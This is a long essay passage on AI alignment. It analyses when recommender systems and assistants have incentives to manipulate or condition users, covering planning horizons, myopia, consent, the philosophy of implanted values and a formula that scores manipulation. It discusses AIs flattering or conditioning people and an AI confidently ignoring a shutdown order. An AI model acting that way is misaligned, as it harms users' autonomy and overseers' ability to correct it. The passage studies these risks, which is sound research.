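Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a long horizon creates an incentive to influence people. Their theorem covers the rule that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, in simple worlds where nothing happens by chance and the AI can permanently change her from one outlook to another. If her average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, then over a long enough horizon the AI does best by changing her, because any loss from changing her happens only once and the gain recurs.

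Suppose ordinary weekends score 4, conditioned weekends score 9, and conditioning her loses 30 points to boredom and irritation. The AI then gains 5 points a weekend, so conditioning her raises its total score if it plans for more than 6 weekends. If conditioned weekends scored only 4.1, it would need to plan for more than 300, or nearly six years. Even a tiny advantage is enough if the AI plans far enough ahead. Real people are less predictable and can change back, as Bob can, but the incentive can remain, as it did in his case.

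Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives. An AI trained to plan two steps ahead can't learn a five-step strategy for changing someone, and it has no incentive to use a two-step strategy that brings reward only on the tenth step. The first limit also applies to good influence. Carroll and colleagues give teaching someone a complex concept as an example of influence that may take many steps, so a horizon short enough to prevent gradual conditioning could also prevent this kind of teaching.

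But short horizons create other incentives, because the AI doesn't count the later harm from its influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards. Suppose a user scores real news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but scores everything at 2 once clickbait has disillusioned him. An AI that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait totals 8 + 2 = 10, while showing news and then clickbait totals 5 + 8 = 13, so an AI that plans two steps ahead starts with news.

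The AI may never show him the clickbait, depending on what "two steps" means. If the interaction ends after two steps, the AI shows him clickbait at the second. If the AI makes a new two-step plan after every action, it never carries out the second step of any plan, so it shows him news forever.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. A longer horizon also brings back the risk of addiction, though they say it is still unclear whether real recommenders learn to addict people.

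Developers can't always find a safe horizon by testing a short one and a long one. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the person alone scores 1 at every step. Influencing her scores −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of 5, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. With a horizon of 6, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence stays ahead up to a horizon of 15 and falls behind at 16. A developer who tested horizons of 4 and 20 would see no influence, but an AI with a horizon of 10 would influence her.

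### One step at a time

The shortest horizon is a single step. Under the rule that Carroll and colleagues call *myopic*, the AI takes whichever action the person, as she is at that step, scores highest for that step alone. The AI leaves the original Bob alone, because later gains from converting him don't count. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It also pushes Derek into poetry, because this satisfies his present ambition and the rule ignores his later misery. A language model that flatters a user to win approval for a single answer may be myopic in the same way.

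It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the length of a session also depends on what the recommender shows next. Suppose developers release such a system, record what happens, retrain its predictions on the new data and release it again. After each round, the predictions better reflect what tends to follow a video when the improved system chooses the later ones. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

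The effective horizon is therefore as long as the period the developers measure. If they train the system to predict whether a user will still be active in a year, it can learn to influence her over a year, even though it only chooses the next video. Carroll and colleagues add that real systems may fall short of this, because accurate predictions are hard to make, users and content keep changing, and recommenders often filter and reorder the results.

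### What she wants and what she says

Even an AI that serves only the person as she is on Monday needs to know which of her Monday wishes to serve. On Monday she wants to become someone who wants to exercise, but she doesn't trust an AI to change her. Harms came up with the exercise wish, using himself as the example, while arguing about this with Seth Herd, who also works on alignment.

Herd suggested that a corrigible AI does what the person wants at every moment. If she doesn't want anyone to manipulate her future values, the AI doesn't want to either. Harms objected that such an AI might manipulate her into wanting to exercise, because that is her underlying preference. He thought it should ignore that preference and follow her instructions, even if her mistrust was unjustified. It could give her certain values if she ordered it to, but it shouldn't do so on its own initiative.

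Herd answered that he hadn't meant the AI should guess. He both wanted and didn't want an AI to manipulate him into exercising, so a good AI should find his wishes confusing too and ask when and how he wanted its help. Harms replied that a person can be confused about what she wants without the AI being confused. An AI that asks only because it is unsure will stop asking once it thinks it knows. If it could read her innermost desires and was confident that it understood them better than she did, it might also ignore an order to shut down. It would leave her as powerless as Queen Alice, whose servants read her body language.

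Harms also asked where Herd would draw the line between guessing at her wishes and listening to her. If she writes in her diary that she wants the AI to do something, that is strong evidence of what she wants, but she hasn't told the AI to do it.

Herd conceded that he would in principle be happy with an AI that did what he wanted instead of what he said, provided it was right. But he thought it would be hard to get an AI's definition of "what I want" exactly right. It might decide that he would rather live in a simulation where everyone celebrated him as a hero than have it improve the real world. So he too preferred to build AIs that follow instructions, although this leaves much of the difficulty with the people giving them. He suspected that Harms's proposal amounted to doing what people want while emphasising instructions and remembering that the AI could be wrong.

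The two men therefore disagree less about the exercise wish than it first seems, since neither wants the AI to change her on its own initiative. Harms's argument matters more as AIs improve, because requiring an AI to ask when it is unsure protects people less as it becomes more confident. A requirement to wait for instructions doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

### The grant and the conditioning again

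"Counting only the present" can mean counting only today's effects, as the myopic rule does. It can also mean weighting the present self, as Harms proposed. An AI that does this can still count effects on Friday, but it judges them by what she wants today. The difference matters for both ways an AI can affect her later choices.

| What the AI could do on Monday | If it counts only today's effects | If it judges later effects by today's values |
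|---|---|---|
| Condition her so that she is easier to please on Friday | No reason to | No reason to |
| Give her money that she can use only on Friday | No reason to, unless it pleases her today | A reason to |
| Give her praise that she enjoys today but that will change her tastes | A reason to | Depends on how much she minds the change |
| Bind itself to go on serving Monday's wishes | No reason to | Sometimes a reason to |

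Both versions remove the AI's motive to condition her in order to score higher on Friday, because the first doesn't count Friday and the second doesn't count her new liking for videos. But the first also removes the motive for the grant, since a weekend by the sea adds nothing to Monday's score. An AI that helps only when the benefit is immediate would be little help with savings, education or medical care.

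Under the second version, the AI still has a motive to make the grant but may change its form. Suppose there is a 20% chance that by Friday she will prefer to stay at home. If the AI gives her cash, the expected score by her Monday values is 0.8 × 9 for the sea plus 0.2 × 4 for home, or 8. If it books a trip that she can't cancel, the score is 9. The AI therefore prefers the booking, unless she tells it on Monday that she wants to keep her options open.

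Another option is to let the AI look one step ahead but include a forecast of later benefits in that step's score. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses this idea to stop agents from resisting changes to their goals. The agent can reject any such change without penalty. It chooses each action for its predicted long-term value under the original goal, calculated as if it would reject changes, though it doesn't actually reject them. Since it could have rejected them without penalty, it gains nothing by preventing people from making them. A similar forecast of Friday's satisfaction would give the grant a score of 9 and restore the AI's motive for it. It would do the same for the conditioning unless the forecast used her Monday values.

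Neither version reliably stops an AI from conditioning her when the conditioning helps now. If she values praise for watching videos at 1 point a day, an AI that counts only today's effects will praise her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and by Friday she will prefer videos to the sea, although the AI never aimed at this. If the AI also counts later effects, judged by her Monday values, it weighs the 5 points she gets from five days of praise against what she loses when her tastes change. It refrains if she would otherwise have gone to the sea, because she would lose 7 points, but goes ahead if she would only have stayed at home, because she would lose 2. Harms's similarity factor would count against this, but it penalises changes in her values however much weight the present gets.

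## Consent beforehand, approval afterwards, and the history of a value

An AI can score outcomes by the preferences a person has on any given day without asking her permission. Yet most people would want to know whether it asked. If she agreed to the conditioning on Monday, it looks less like manipulation, and if she is still glad of it in December, her friends may feel they have no right to object. Others would want to know how she acquired her new tastes, regardless of what she says about them now.

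### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order he gives while he can hear the song. Psychiatrists call it a "Ulysses contract" when a patient who is well agrees to be treated during a future episode of illness, even if he refuses treatment then. Alice's standing order against unhealthy food is a mild contract of this kind.

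The argument for letting consent settle the matter is that a person has authority over her own mind and uses it when she agrees to an influence, so nobody has imposed that influence on her. The case of Ulysses makes this persuasive because the Sirens' song causes his change of mind and the change is brief. Once the ship has passed the Sirens, he will again agree with his order to be kept tied to the mast.

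Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her, and asks her to regard his middle-aged self as someone else. Unlike Ulysses, he may never return to his earlier view, and he may have thought carefully before abandoning it. If his wife keeps her promise, she lets the young man bind an older man who no longer shares his values.

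An AI that agrees to hold a person to the values she held on Monday is in the wife's position. The shield avoids most of the difficulty, because it restricts what the propagandist can do and she can lift it whenever she likes. But suppose she tells the AI to keep blocking him even if she later asks to hear him out. When she asks on Friday, the AI has to decide whether something like the Sirens' song has changed her mind or she has reconsidered, and her consent on Monday doesn't help it decide.

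Consent can also expire. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself a heroin addict so that she can observe the effects firsthand. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire but can't. As Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*, Mele uses this case against the theory that a desire acquired autonomously stays autonomous for good. Mele suggested that a person doesn't autonomously possess a desire during a period when she rationally judges it best to shed it but can't.

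The specialist fails this condition, even though she consented fully and knew more about heroin than almost anyone. The conditioned person passes it because she sees no reason to stop liking videos, even though she may be unable to. Mele offered this only as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that her new taste is autonomous.

### What she agreed to

One reader of *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argued that some cases are clear-cut, because people can consent to manipulation and we then call it therapy or life coaching. Another replied that the number of people who consent to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them is not close to zero. In the second reader's view, people who consent are predicting, from what they know of the therapist's character and abilities, that their future selves will find the changes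 beneficial. They aren't agreeing to regard whatever the therapist does as help.

A person can agree to a method or to a result. In the lesson, she agrees to a method, hearing arguments and thinking about them, without knowing where they will lead. In the exercise wish, she wants a result but rejects one method. An AI that treated agreement to one as agreement to both could add hypnosis to the lesson because she had asked to learn, or rearrange her brain because she had wanted to enjoy exercise.

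A third reader proposed that an AI should get someone's explicit consent before changing her preferences, but that honesty is enough if it affects only her predictions and, through them, her plans. The reader finds burgers more satisfying than salads and would probably let an agent reverse this, but would want it to ask first. The rule gives sensible results for salads and for news of a closed shop. It is harder to apply to the philosophy lesson, because the AI may not know in advance whether the arguments will change only what the student believes or also what she cares about. It could at least warn her that philosophy sometimes changes people's values.

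L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a deeper problem. Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul's subject is rational choice, but her argument extends to consent:

1. To give informed consent to a change, a person has to be able to judge how good or bad it would be for her.
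2. Some experiences are so new that she can't know what they are like until she has them.
3. Some of these also change what she values, so her present values are a poor guide to how she will judge her new life.
4. She therefore can't give informed consent to them in advance.

The best reply is that the first premise demands too much. A patient who has never had a stroke can consent to an operation that carries a small risk of one, because doctors can tell him how strokes have affected other people. Similar evidence could inform someone about a change in her values. Paul doubts that such evidence can settle these choices, because a person who relied on it would be planning her life by statistics instead of by her own sense of what matters. She suggests that someone can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

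This suits the lesson, since a person may well want to find out what she will think once she has heard the arguments. But the AI may already have a good idea of what that will be. If it has taught the same lesson to 10,000 people, and 7,000 of them later gave away part of their savings, it knows much more than she does about how she is likely to change. Her consent means more if the AI tells her that figure first.

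Defining manipulation as influence without consent is also circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Suppose the AI spends a weekend making the person curious about conditioning, and on Monday she agrees to it. We can discount her agreement only if we have already judged that the AI's influence over the weekend was manipulation. Developers could ask for consent before the AI has had much chance to influence her decision and give her time to consult someone else. That would make her consent more trustworthy, but it wouldn't define manipulation.

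### Approval that the influence produced

Asking for approval afterwards avoids Paul's problem. Someone who has lived with a change knows things about it that she couldn't have known beforehand, which seems to make her a better judge of it. A child who hates practising scales may thank her piano teacher when she is thirty.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that knowing more makes her a better judge, because the influence may have changed her standards. Successful brainwashing passes the test of approval afterwards by design, because the brainwasher is trying to produce that approval. It also passes when an AI scores everything by final preferences. Byrnes says we should ideally judge an influence beforehand rather than in hindsight.

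Later disapproval is more informative than later approval. Suppose that 90% of people later approve of real help, 30% approve of ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips, and everyone approves of complete brainwashing. Approval is three times as likely after help as after ordinary manipulation, but slightly less likely than after brainwashing. Disapproval is seven times as likely after ordinary manipulation as after help, and it rules out complete brainwashing. A complaint is therefore worth investigating, even though people also complain about help they needed. But a developer who never hears a complaint can't tell whether the assistant is helping people very well or manipulating them very thoroughly.

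One possible repair is to consult selves whom the influence never reached. A reader of Byrnes's essay summarised, with some uncertainty, a proposal of this kind from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI considers the long-term future self that the person would become after each action it could take. It takes an action only if all these selves, on the whole, like it. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world filled with paperclips. The self who saw it approves. The others can ask an honest AI what the world would look like if they had seen it, and almost all of them hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

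The verdict depends on how much weight each self gets. In one of the reader's examples, a single powerful experience would shift someone's concern one unit away from dogs and towards cats, and no available experience would shift it back. If the selves who eventually have the experience and those who never do get equal weight, the combined view moves half a unit towards cats. The reader pointed out that the experience might deserve less weight if arranging it were complex and strange, or more weight if shielding her from it were complex and strange.

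The lesson could also fail this test. Selves who never had the lesson might see the self who did giving away her travel money and conclude that someone had taken advantage of her. They might change their minds if they heard the arguments, but the test would then depend on what she would think on reflection.

### Requiring both

Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires a person's agreement both before and after, could be extended to all influence. Prior consent would guard against cases where the influence changes how the person judges it, and later approval would guard against cases where the person wrongly predicted its effects.

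| Case | Does she agree on Monday? | Does she approve on Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| The grant | Yes, if she accepts the money | Yes |
| The conditioning | No | Yes |
| The lesson | To the lesson, but not specifically to her new concern | Probably |
| The shield | Yes, she asks for it | Yes |
| The exercise wish, if the AI simply changes her | To the result, but not to the method | Probably |

The combined test rejects the conditioning and the forced version of the exercise wish. It permits the grant and the shield, and it permits the lesson if agreeing to a method is enough. It also permits conditioning that she asks for. If she agrees on Monday to let the AI condition her to love videos and is delighted with the result on Friday, she has both consented beforehand and approved afterwards. If she understood the offer, this is probably a foolish choice rather than manipulation, although a good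 assistant might still have tried to talk her out of it.

Requiring both consent beforehand and approval afterwards would forbid a great deal of good influence. A two-year-old can't consent to becoming honest, or to learning the language she would need to give consent. Her approval at thirty comes partly from the values her parents gave her, so it is open to the same suspicion as a brainwashed person's. Guardians could consent on a child's behalf, but parents are usually also the ones influencing her. A better answer is to require consent only from people who already have settled values to consult. Parents would instead have a duty to leave the child able to question what they taught her.

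The requirement is too strict for adults as well. A man whose friend tells him, unasked, that he drinks too much may be furious that evening and grateful a year later. If he had already asked his friends to be frank with him, that would have met the requirement, but the people who most need such a conversation seldom ask for it.

Still, an AI can ask more easily than a friend at a party can, and it can keep asking. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a person tell the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report anything she might object to. The AI might then admit that it likes pink ponies and keeps describing possible futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are, and she could tell it to stop. Another reader feared that an AI could influence him in ways he would expect to be severe manipulation if he considered the plan beforehand, but wouldn't recognise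 as manipulation at the time. It might also steer him away from asking. The first reader answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. If so, the veto is most dependable when the AI already has good aims and the person needs it least.

### Identical values, one set implanted overnight

The person reports both her permission and her satisfaction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looks instead at how her desires fit together. People have desires about their desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. According to Frankfurt, an addict who is happy to be moved by his craving has made it his own, while one who hates the craving may be more like its victim. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of his mind, how he came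 to have it makes no difference to his responsibility for acting on it. Cyr calls this kind of account "structuralist". Such an account implies that the conditioned person's love of videos is fully hers on Friday.

Part of the appeal of this view is that nobody chose the influences that first formed her. If an origin outside a person's control were enough to make a value foreign to her, she might have no values of her own. Frankfurt's opponents reply with an argument about psychological twins, which Weimer endorses:

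1. Two people could have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities, although one developed them in the ordinary way and someone implanted them in the other against her will.
2. Only the first of them governs herself when she lives by those values.
3. If present structure were all that mattered, there would be no such difference between them.
4. So self-government depends partly on history.

In one of Mele's best-known examples, manipulators secretly turn a woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. In his 2025 paper, a person who worked hard to become exceptionally nice receives a killer's values overnight, without consenting, and acts on them the next morning. Mele expects most readers to feel at least somewhat inclined to say she isn't morally responsible.

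Talbert (2009) resists that verdict in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. If Beth maliciously injures someone after the change, she shows her victim real ill will, because she treats her own desires as reason enough to hurt him. The victim can reasonably resent this without knowing how she became cruel. This is a strong answer about blame, but it doesn't excuse the manipulators, who wronged Beth by implanting her new values even if she is to blame for acting on them. Judging an AI's act on Monday likewise means judging what the AI did to the person.

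Others deny that the twins could be exactly alike. Weimer reports David Shoemaker's suggestion that victims of mind control lack the ability to examine and revise their implanted desires. But a controller can leave that ability intact and make the new values so central that the victim uses them to examine everything else. Likewise, the conditioned person might reflect at length on which videos to watch without ever asking whether watching videos is worth her time.

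If a value's history matters, we need a way to tell which histories are bad. John Christman originally proposed that a value is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and her approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. This test is better than asking whether she likes the value, because someone might love videos and still be appalled by a log of how the AI had praised her into loving them.

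Christman later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the value after sustained critical reflection in light of its history. Weimer objects that her present mind determines how she would respond, so the test, like Frankfurt's view, can't distinguish between twins who have the same present mind but different histories. An AI that also conditioned her to like being conditioned could show her the whole log without upsetting her.

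Mele looks at the process itself. On his account, a value isn't authentically hers if it arrived in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as rationally assessing her values, and left her practically unable to shed it. This doesn't rely on her verdict at all. In the 2025 paper, he argues that someone isn't morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

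- for years, his values kept him from even wanting to do such a thing;
- he was morally responsible for having those values;
- very recent manipulation, to which he didn't consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracts him;
- as a result, he either can't bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of values that the manipulation gave him.

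Consent therefore matters as part of the history. Mele's list fits an overnight reversal much better than the year of evening recommendations, which involved no sudden change. The person's new tastes may still not be fully her own, since Mele describes only one way to lose responsibility. But his theory was made for overnight implants, and it needs extending before we can use it to judge influence that arrives in small daily amounts.

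Mele's requirement is negative. It rules out certain histories but doesn't require a good one. His example is Athena, a woman who comes into existence by magic with a full set of adult values and the ability to drop any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible for her first act. An observer judging an AI's influence on someone therefore only needs to look for influences that bypassed the person's judgment, and doesn't have to find a respectable origin for everything the person cares about.

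### Adaptation and schooling

A requirement about a value's history also explains what is wrong with the fox's contempt for the grapes, which arose through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, which could lead to the same indifference to grapes.

Not every preference that began with a lost option is suspect. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess would rightly resent being told that this love isn't really hers. Whole ways of life are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* grants that the values behind a life of pure obedience may be deeply problematic even when someone embraces it freely, but points out that people in diverse societies disagree about such values.

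Elster suggests checking whether a preference survives when a missing option returns. A preference that adapted to the lack of the option tends to reverse, while one that came from experience tends to last. If the grant makes a trip to the sea possible and the person immediately wants to go, her earlier contentment at home was probably adaptation. But the conditioned person would stay home even with a train ticket. The AI changed her tastes directly instead of restricting her options, so restoring an option doesn't reveal its influence, and her new preference looks as durable as one she learned from experience.

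Whether teaching counts as education or indoctrination may depend on what the pupil can do afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the idea that if someone's education removed her ability to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would govern her. By this standard, the philosophy lesson was education if the person can later find a flaw in the argument and care less about future generations as a result. The AI could check on Friday by giving her the best objection it knows and seeing whether she takes it seriously. This check is imperfect, because an indoctrinated person may discuss objections fluently while judging each one by the doctrine.

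Some accounts in the same entry also require enough self-respect and self-trust to form one's own point of view. An AI tutor that constantly corrected its pupil, and was always right, might leave her reasoning intact but make her unwilling to rely on it without checking with the tutor, and no one could see this effect from a single lesson.

### If nobody's will is uncaused

Philosophers agree that brainwashing is a standard example of lost autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they have reached no consensus about how it prevents people from governing themselves. In an essay from May 2026, Byrnes offers a reason to expect that no definition will be found:

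1. We call someone's act manipulated when we trace its causes and arrive at another person's will instead of her own.
2. We stop tracing when we reach a will because we imagine wills as having no causes.
3. In fact, every will has causes.
4. So the tracing has no correct place to stop, and the difference between counsel and manipulation may have no exact definition.

In his example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does. When Ahmed presses it, we feel that Bob's will was the real cause and that Ahmed was Bob's instrument. The second premise comes from Byrnes's account of how people understand one another. Someone watching a man reach for his coffee can't predict each movement but can predict that he will drink it, and she explains this by saying that he wants to. In Byrnes's view, she also pictures this wanting as uncaused, so the man seems less free when a cause is discovered. Byrnes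 says he might see himself as partly a puppet of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases. He presents his conclusion as his current guess.

Some philosophers would accept much of this and draw a stronger conclusion. If incompatibilists are right that living in a deterministic universe is like being reprogrammed, then in such a universe the lesson threatens her autonomy just as the conditioning does. Compatibilists think a will can have causes and still be free, and several of Byrnes's readers replied with similar arguments.

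One reader described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, H and A each have preferences, A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. If this describes what Bob did to Ahmed, we can identify some manipulation without tracing anything to an uncaused will. Byrnes answered that no particular example has to mention free will, and that he had tried to cover other definitions elsewhere in the essay. The reader's description fits Bob's lie, but it doesn't cover the conditioned person, who has no false beliefs. Extending it to include changed preferences would again require saying which changes are bad.

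A similar reply uses control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems regulate themselves. A thermostat controls for a temperature because it acts to shrink the gap between the present temperature and the target, and everything it does has a cause. "Wanting" could have an equally clear meaning. Byrnes agreed that well-defined notions of this sort exist, but thought it pointless to argue over whether the everyday word really refers to them. The reply also leaves out where the target came from. A thermostat works the same way whoever set it, but a charge of manipulation is often about who shaped a person's wants and how they did it.

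The strongest reply challenges the second premise. One reader counted himself most free when the most important explanation of his action ends in his own psychological state, rather than in his surroundings or someone else's scheming. An explanation can end somewhere even though the causes go back further. Fire investigators can trace a fire to an arsonist without denying that his actions had earlier causes. If Bob tells the truth about the button, Ahmed's own wishes explain why he presses it, but if Bob lies, the lie is much of the explanation. However, importance comes in degrees and depends partly on what the investigator wants to know, so people can use this distinction, but it is perhaps not exact enough to build into an AI.

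Byrnes also worries about capable AIs. He argues that the better an AI can model a person, the less sense it makes to say that she is expressing her own agency, since even her deepest desires depend on her biology and situation. A sufficiently capable AI might see her as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks. He compares the idea of manipulation to the intuition that the moon follows him as he walks at night. That intuition would do no harm if he worked at NASA, because he would calculate the moon's path using other models. Similarly, an AI could keep the idea of manipulation but plan its conversations using a model of people that doesn't include it.

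A compatibilist can answer that being predictable doesn't make someone a puppet. A woman's friends may be certain that she will refuse a bribe because they know she is honest. An AI may be equally certain that she will accept one after two weeks of flattery, because of the effect the flattery will have on her. An accurate model of her would have to include this difference to predict what she would do once the flattery stopped. The AI would therefore have the information to tell the two cases apart, but having an accurate model wouldn't make it care about the difference.

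## Comparison with what the person would have wanted without the AI

To make an AI treat manipulation differently from help, developers could penalise it whenever a person's values differ from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. The greater the difference, the more suspect the AI's influence. The values the person would have had are the no-AI baseline, which formal papers describe with a "null policy", under which the AI exists but never acts.

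The baseline is fairer to the AI than comparing her values on Friday with those on Monday. If she would have tired of the sea anyway, the AI isn't to blame. The criterion also doesn't depend on her own verdict, which the AI may have shaped, or on whether her earlier or later self is the better judge.

### A score for manipulation

Harms turned the criterion into a formula in 2024, alongside his measure of power:

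manipulation = (1 + max(0, −empowerment)) / similarity − 1

Empowerment is, as before, the change in her expected power that the AI causes. The numerator is 1 if the AI increases her power and 1.5 if it reduces her power by half a unit. A loss of power therefore raises the score, with no matching reduction for a gain.

Similarity, which again runs from 0 to 1, compares two sets of probabilities for the values she might hold, one with the AI acting as it does and one with the null policy. Harms gives one example of a suitable function:

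similarity = exp(−*D*), where *D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of each set of values with the AI, *q* is its probability without the AI, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Harms assumes that no set of values has a probability of exactly zero, so similarity never reaches 0 and the division is always defined. Subtracting 1 gives a score of 0 to an AI that leaves both her power and her values as they were.

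Here is an invented example. Suppose she can have only two sets of values, A, which favour the sea, and B, which favour videos. Without the AI, she would hold A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The AI conditions her, and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. Then:

*D* = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

Similarity is exp(−1.76), or about 0.172. If she loses no power, the manipulation score is 1/0.172 − 1, or about 4.8. If the conditioning also reduced her power by half a unit, the score would be about 7.7.

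The same numbers can apply to the other cases. In the lesson, A is indifference to future generations and B is concern for them. In the shield, A is the woman's own values and B is the propagandist's values.

| Case, if she loses no power | Chance of B without the AI | Chance of B with the AI | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The conditioning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| The lesson | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
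| The shield | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| The AI refuses to block the propagandist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

This comparison scores the grant and the conditioning correctly. But it scores the lesson as badly as the conditioning, and does the same to the AI that kept her values intact at her request, while an AI that ignored her request would score 0.

### Matching odds and changed people

The divergence depends only on the probabilities of A and B, not on what A and B are. Changing someone's favourite beach scores the same as moving her from kindness to cruelty, if the probabilities are the same.

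It also treats some changes more harshly than others for no good reason. If she would have kept A with probability 0.999 and a lesson makes A and B equally likely, the AI scores 14.8. If A and B were equally likely without the AI and it raises the probability of A to 0.999, it scores only about 1. So an AI that introduces someone to a way of life she would never have considered scores much worse than one that all but decides a question she would have had to settle for herself. A different similarity function could avoid this.

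A deeper problem is that the probabilities describe what an observer would expect if he knew only the AI's policy. Imagine that without the AI, half of its users would become cooks and half teachers. The AI talks every future cook into teaching and every future teacher into cooking. Half of them still end up as cooks, so similarity is 1 and manipulation is 0, even though the AI has redirected everyone. In a footnote about measuring power, Harms mentions a related AI that draws a random number and uses it to choose both a person's values and what to optimise for. If it drew the values with their natural odds, manipulation would again be 0. To detect what either AI is doing, we would have to make the comparison separately for each person, using everything we knew about her.

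Harms's score for an AI to maximise multiplies empowerment by similarity. He used a product because he couldn't say how much value change a given gain in power would justify, and a product at least requires both factors to be high. But multiplying still sets a trade-off between them, so a large enough gain in power can outweigh a change in values. An AI that gives her 1 unit of power and leaves her values alone scores 1. If it gives her 6 units and conditions her as in the example, it scores 6 × 0.172, or 1.03, so it would choose the conditioning.

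### Lessons the AI would have to undo

Harms called the comparison a bad choice because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He still used it in his formula because he knew of nothing better and thought it was good enough for toy problems.

This comparison can also reward the AI for changing her back after a lesson, which is worse than discouraging teaching. Harms warned that an AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had come to value because of it. In the example, a second intervention that returned her chance of holding B to 0.1 would improve the score from 4.8 to 0, even though the AI would have tampered with her twice.

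In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes says Harms understates how bad this stopgap is. He makes a similar complaint about impact minimisation, which covers proposals to penalise an AI for large effects on the world. Changing someone's goals tends to have large effects, so such a penalty might discourage manipulation. But good counsel also changes people's goals, and the penalty doesn't distinguish it from manipulation.

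One of Harms's readers suggested a more lenient comparison. When someone asks for a philosophy lesson, the AI would consider the simple ways of giving one and how much each would be likely to change her, then choose a typical one. Suppose that ordinary lessons would leave her with a 30% to 50% chance of caring about future generations. A lesson that raised the chance to 90% would be suspect, and so would one designed to keep it at 10%. If the AI thought it was about to influence her more or less than she wanted, it could also ask her.

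What the person would have wanted without the AI seems to me a better baseline than inaction for anything she has asked for, because asking for a lesson means accepting roughly the influence that lessons have.

Harms liked the idea but saw a way to abuse it. Suppose a propagandist rewards AIs for brainwashing the people they serve. An AI allowed to influence the person it serves by a certain amount could use that influence to promote the propagandist's message and collect the reward. The permission therefore has to specify the kind of influence as well as the amount.

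### Outsiders, replacements and back-ups

An AI can't defend people against manipulation by others if it has to keep their values close to what they would have been without the AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised this problem in a comment on Harms's proposal, and thought it held even if people asked the AI to defend them.

Harms replied that the problem was worse, because the AI couldn't even give people general tools, such as a fortress, if they might use them to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it would itself manipulate people for whoever would have reached them without it. If she moved somewhere the propagandist couldn't find her, the AI would have to deliver his message. Harms called his version "obviously inadequate".

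Dai also asked what the world would be like if the AI did nothing. Harms had noticed that the AI's owners would presumably switch off a machine that never acted and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, those changed values are part of the baseline, so the first AI has a reason to make the same changes. Suppose a replacement would have given the person in the example a 90% chance of holding B. The first AI then scores 4.8 if it leaves her alone and 0 if it conditions her. The replacement may follow the same rule and base its choice on what its own replacement would do, in which case each AI brainwashes her because it expects the next one to.

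A manipulator can also escape blame if another would have done the same thing. Suppose one AI conditions her on Monday, and a second AI would have done so on Tuesday if it had found her unchanged. Without the first AI, she would have ended up just as fond of videos, so the first AI scores 0. The second AI also scores 0, because it never acted. Similarly, an assassin who shoots a man has killed him, even if a second assassin was about to shoot. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it is a problem for any theory that identifies causes by asking what would have happened without them.

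Pre-emption could be common among commercial AIs. If five video apps would all have given her much the same tastes, the maker of each can say that removing its app would have changed nothing. We could find their joint effect by imagining all five removed, but then we have to decide which other influences to remove. Removing the propagandist gives the right answer in the shield case. Removing her friends, her teachers and the newspapers as well would leave a baseline that describes nobody's life. To choose which influences to remove, we would already need the distinction between them that we hoped to get from the baseline.

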